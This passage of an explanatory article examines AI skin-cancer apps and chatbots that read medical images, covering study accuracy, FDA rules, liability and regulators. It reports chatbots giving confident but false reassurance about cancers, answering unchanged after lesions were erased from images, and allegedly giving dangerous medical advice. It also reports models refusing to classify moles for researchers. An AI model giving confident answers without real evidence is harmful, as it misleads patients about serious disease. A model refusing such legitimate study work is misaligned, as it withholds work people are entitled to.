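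Two studies tested products that Americans can use now or could use recently. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* (Shah and Agarwal, 2026) tested ChatGPT and three skin apps that cost $5 to $10 a week on 102 photographs, half of them showing cancers of various kinds. *From ABCD to AI* (Andrei, Nodiți-Cuc and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three chatbots called spots benign or malignant in 100 close-up photographs, half of them showing malignant spots. Biopsies had confirmed the diagnoses in both sets.

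| Product | Study | Cancers identified | Harmless spots identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Shah and Agarwal | 30 of 51 (59%) | 41 of 51 (80%) |
| Skin Scanner | Shah and Agarwal | 26 of 51 (51%) | 31 of 51 (61%) |
| Rash ID | Shah and Agarwal | 22 of 51 (43%) | 33 of 51 (65%) |
| Rash Detector | Shah and Agarwal | 17 of 51 (33%) | 42 of 51 (82%) |
| Grok 4 | Andrei and colleagues | 26 of 50 (52%) | 41 of 50 (82%) |
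| GPT-5 | Andrei and colleagues | 24 of 50 (48%) | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| Gemini 3 | Andrei and colleagues | 24 of 50 (48%) | 47 of 50 (94%) |

The two studies used different photographs, so the table doesn't show that GPT-5 is worse than GPT-4o. The figures are also rough because each study included only about 50 cancers. The confidence interval for 24 of 50, for example, runs from about 35% to 62%. Even so, every product missed at least 40% of the cancers.

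All three chatbots in the second study missed the same 20 cancers, so asking another chatbot would often have given the same false reassurance. Gemini 3's average confidence rating was 85% when it classified a cancer as benign, only slightly lower than when it was right, so users can't assume that a confident answer is correct.

The apps look even worse among ordinary users, because few moles are cancers. Suppose 1,000 people each photograph one spot, and 10 of the spots are cancer. An app with the average accuracy of the four products that Shah and Agarwal tested (47% sensitivity and 72% specificity) would flag about 5 of the cancers and about 280 harmless spots, so only about 1 in 60 flagged spots would be cancer. If the app called a spot harmless, the chance that it was cancer would fall only slightly, from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 135.

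A European review counted 38 apps using AI to detect skin cancer in May 2026, according to Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Reveals Gaps in Safety, Privacy, and Validation for Dermatology Apps* (2026). The makers of only 32% disclosed how far they had tested their apps on patients, and the makers of 21% said they had trained them on a range of skin tones. Only one of the 17 apps that had appeared since the reviewers' 2024 search had peer-reviewed evidence.

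### Skin tools that the FDA has authorised

The FDA has authorised at least three devices that use software to assess a suspicious spot, all for doctors.

| Device | What it measures | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| MelaFind (approved 2011) | Light of several wavelengths | Dermatologists deciding whether to do a biopsy |
| Nevisense (approved 2017) | How the skin conducts electricity | Dermatologists deciding whether to do a biopsy |
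| DermaSensor (De Novo, 2024) | An optical signal from the skin | Doctors who aren't dermatologists, deciding whether to refer patients aged 40 and over |

A doctor must already have found a spot suspicious before using any of these devices on it. DermaSensor's indications for use, quoted by Innolitics, exclude screening. The FDA's category for such devices covers only prescription devices that give a physician a second opinion (FDA, *Product Classification*).

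In March 2026 the FDA moved MelaFind and Nevisense from Class III to Class II. The special controls in the FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) are stricter than those for radiology software, which set no minimum accuracy. A maker must show that the device alone catches at least 90% of the cancers most likely to spread, or justify a lower figure on clinical grounds. It must also show that doctors are more accurate with the device than without it, and collect data after the device goes on sale unless the FDA decides that the premarket evidence is sufficient.

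Most of the FDA's outside advisers had thought there was too little information to write such controls. The agency disagreed, partly because doctors use these devices only as an aid. When commenters worried that the public might end up using them, the FDA answered that the category excludes untrained users, who would bring different risks.

No app that judges skin-cancer risk for consumers appears to have FDA authorisation as of early December 2026. In Europe, however, Skin Analytics (2026) announced in June 2026 that it had clearance in the highest risk class for DERM Zero, which assesses possible skin cancers from ordinary smartphone photographs. The company's older product already handles one in nine urgent skin-cancer assessments in England.

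### Why a patient's version needs a new submission

The FDA's guidance on change plans uses a made-up program as an example. The program measures features of a skin spot, such as its colour and growth, to help a primary care provider with diagnosis. Its maker has an authorised plan to extend it from one specified camera to smartphones and tablets. The maker can add two smartphones without asking the FDA again, because their cameras meet the plan's specifications and the program is equally accurate with them. Adding a heat-sensing camera requires a new submission because the plan doesn't mention that technology.

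The maker then wants to release a version for patients, which would use the same algorithm to analyse the spot and tell users when to see a dermatologist. This also needs a new submission, because the FDA sees "many new, unconsidered risks" in showing patients the result.

Suppose the program has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. A doctor uses it on 1,000 spots that already look suspicious, of which 100 are cancer. The program flags 90 of the cancers and 180 harmless spots, so one alarm in three is correct. The doctor can still refer some of the 10 patients whose cancers it missed, because of how the spot looks or because the patient says it has bled.

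Now suppose that 1,000 members of the public use the program on their own spots, of which 10 are cancer. It flags 9 cancers and 198 harmless spots, so only one in 23 flagged spots is cancer. It misses one cancer, and nobody else is checking that spot. With a million users, the program would miss 1,000 cancers and send 198,000 people with harmless spots to dermatologists, who already have long waiting lists in many places.

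The 90% figure might not hold for the public either. In its 2026 order, the FDA says that choosing the right spots for these devices takes a trained clinician, and it requires makers to test the devices on spots that trained clinicians would select. A patient may photograph the large brown mole that has been there since childhood and ignore a small new one on the back. The photographs may also be blurred or badly lit.

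None of this rules out a consumer version. Andrei and colleagues point out that specialists are the first to identify only about half of new melanomas, and that nearly everyone survives five years if doctors find the cancer before it spreads, compared with 35% once it has reached distant parts of the body. A good app could save the lives of people who would never have made an appointment. Its maker would have to test it with ordinary people taking their own photographs, much as IDx tested its retinal software with clinic staff who had never photographed an eye.

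### Chatbots that accept X-rays and scans

General chatbots accept almost any image, and people increasingly upload medical ones. Researchers have tested chatbots on many kinds of scans, with uneven results.

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested radiologists and chatbots on 50 difficult cases. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best chatbot, 30%. Because even experts find these cases hard, the results are weak evidence of how well a chatbot would diagnose an ordinary broken wrist.

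Chatbots don't always do well on simpler tasks, though. In a study of children's chest X-rays, public chatbots were right 31% of the time on average, according to UW Medicine's *AI fails to reliably detect pediatric pneumonia on X-ray*. They recognised only 18% of normal X-rays as normal, so the parent of a healthy child would usually have got a false alarm. When researchers showed a chatbot the same X-ray again, it gave the same answer only 46% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

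Chatbots did well at spotting scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine, in a test of five models, including Grok 4 and ChatGPT 4o, on 171 X-rays. The researchers thought the chatbots could help educate patients with simple spine conditions but would need to be much more accurate before patients relied on them widely, AuntMinnie's *LLMs excel at scoliosis detection on spine x-rays* reported. Scoliosis is easier to see on an X-ray than pneumonia, which can appear as a faint shadow.

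Newer models interpret images better than older ones but are not yet dependable. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra accurately located the pancreas on an abdominal CT scan. However, the six models in the study often found the right place without correctly identifying the structure there. On tasks that required both, they scored between 14 and 24 points, compared with 57 for specialised software and 82 for people.

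A correct answer may also depend little on the image. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (November 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed the disease from an image and asked models about the image again. The models could give the same answer even though the evidence for it was gone. The commercial models included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The researchers shrank the images to at most 768 pixels on the longer side, so the models might do better with full-size scans. But if a model guesses from the question or the type of scan, its accuracy on a test set is a poor guide to its accuracy for an unusual patient.

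### Is a general chatbot a medical device?

Companies usually deny any medical purpose. OpenAI states in its terms that its services aren't intended for diagnosing or treating a health condition. In January 2026 it still launched ChatGPT Health, a separate section where users can connect their medical records and fitness apps and ask about them. OpenAI said it had developed the section with physicians and meant it to support medical care, not replace it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, went further in October 2024 by publicly inviting people to submit X-rays and MRI scans to Grok for analysis.

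Andrei and colleagues also wanted to test GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but these models consistently refused to classify a mole as benign or malignant. The researchers took the refusals as a sign that developers know how fragile such diagnoses are, though fear of lawsuits would explain them equally well. The refusals are company policy, not a legal requirement, so the next versions may give a diagnosis.

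Commercial chatbots are currently outside the FDA's purview, according to MedTech Dive. The agency's August discussion paper on generative AI treats patient-facing products as potentially riskier, but it concerns products that are already devices. It doesn't settle whether a general chatbot becomes a device when somebody uploads an X-ray.

The argument that a general-purpose chatbot doesn't need FDA clearance rests on its intended use, which depends on the maker's intent. The same chatbot writes poems and explains tax forms, and the user supplies the medical purpose. People also look up their symptoms in search engines and medical textbooks, which nobody regulates as devices. If a company needed clearance just because it knew people asked medical questions, every search engine would need it. A company could hardly test a chatbot for every disease and type of image before release, so if clearance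 were required, it would probably block all medical questions, and people without a doctor would lose a source of information that is often good.

A chatbot can arguably be a device because it analyzes an image of one person's mole and tells them what it probably is, as MelApp did, whereas a search engine returns a general page about melanoma. The decision-support exclusion doesn't cover such software, and a disclaimer doesn't settle intended use, as WHOOP found. Inviting users to upload X-rays advertises a medical use, regardless of the terms of service.

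Both arguments are strong, but they apply to different products. An ordinary chatbot that accepts photographs is hard to call a device under the current rules. A section of a chatbot that its maker designs for health, tests with doctors and promotes for understanding personal test results looks much more like a device, at least if it interprets images. The FDA could apply its existing rules to that section without regulating the rest of the chatbot.

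Drawing the line there is a problem because users can put the same question to the ordinary chatbot, which might run on the same model. The rule would protect only the people who used the health section, and it would reward companies for saying nothing about medicine while their users kept uploading scans. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic illnesses, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. That would probably take a new law, because the current definition of a device depends on a product's intended purpose.

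### Whole-body MRI for healthy people

Companies such as Prenuvo and Ezra sell MRI scans of most of the body to people without symptoms, who hope to find cancer or other disease early. Most customers pay for the scan themselves.

The FDA regulates the products involved, so makers of MRI machines need clearance, as do makers of software that sharpens fast scans or marks possible tumours. But federal law bars the FDA from interfering with a doctor's decision to use a legally marketed device on a patient. The agency doesn't decide whether scanning healthy people is worthwhile, and clinics don't have to show it that their customers live longer.

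The FDA took this position on whole-body CT scans, which clinics sold to healthy people in the early 2000s. It said it knew of no evidence that the scans were effective for people without symptoms, and it barred the makers of CT machines from promoting them for that purpose. Clinics could still offer the scans, even though CT exposes people to radiation. The FDA has less reason to be concerned about MRI, which doesn't.

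The main risk of an MRI scan for a healthy person is unnecessary follow-up tests. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 customers have a serious disease that the scan could reveal, and it finds 9. If radiologists also see something unclear in 15% of the other 990, about 149 people will need more scans or even a biopsy. The American College of Radiology said in 2023 that there wasn't enough evidence to recommend whole-body screening for people without symptoms, risk factors or a family history of disease.

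Adding AI could make this better or worse. When software cleared for patients with symptoms is used on healthy customers, a larger share of its alarms will be false, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The clinic can still use it, because doctors may use a cleared device outside its indications. Unlike someone who asks a chatbot, though, the clinic's customer has a radiologist who reads the scan and is responsible for the report.

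### Who else can act

The FDA's limits leave a good deal to other bodies, and each of them can reach only part of the problem.

| Body | What it can act on | What it can't easily reach |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Apps and software with a medical purpose | General chatbots with no medical claim; doctors' decisions to scan |
| FTC | Misleading claims and unsupported promises of accuracy | A wrong answer from a company that promised nothing |
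| State medical boards | Licensed doctors, including those who read MRI scans | Software, and companies that employ no doctors |
| State attorneys general | Deceptive or unfair business practices in their state | Products nationwide, unless states cooperate |
| Courts | Harm to a particular person | Harm that nobody notices or can prove |

The FTC can act without settling whether a product is a medical device. Morgan Lewis' *Increased FTC Enforcement as FDA Deregulates Low-Risk Health IT Devices* presented the mole-app cases as part of a wider pattern in which the FTC became more active as the FDA stepped back. The FTC would find it difficult to bring a case like MelApp against a chatbot whose maker says plainly that it isn't for diagnosis. Ohlhausen's objection would also be stronger, since few people could claim that the advertising had promised them the equivalent of a dermatologist.

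Medical boards license people, so a chatbot has no licence to revoke. Since January 2026, California's licensing boards have been able to act against companies whose AI products falsely suggest that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. This power doesn't cover a chatbot that tells a user a mole looks harmless without suggesting that the advice comes from a licensed professional.

State attorneys general have taken the most ambitious action so far. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* in Tech Policy Press. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says that it has built strong protections for young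 users and wants to work with the states. The suits concern ChatGPT's safety in general, so even if the states win, the result might not include any standard for reading medical images.

In a private lawsuit, the injured person must prove what caused the injury. Suppose a man shows a chatbot a mole, and it answers that the mole is probably harmless but that he should see a doctor if it changes. A year later he learns that he has melanoma. The company made no claim of accuracy, no licensed doctor was involved, and the FDA doesn't treat the chatbot as a device. To win damages, he would have to show that he would otherwise have seen a doctor in time and that an earlier diagnosis would have changed the outcome, and he might not have kept the conversation.
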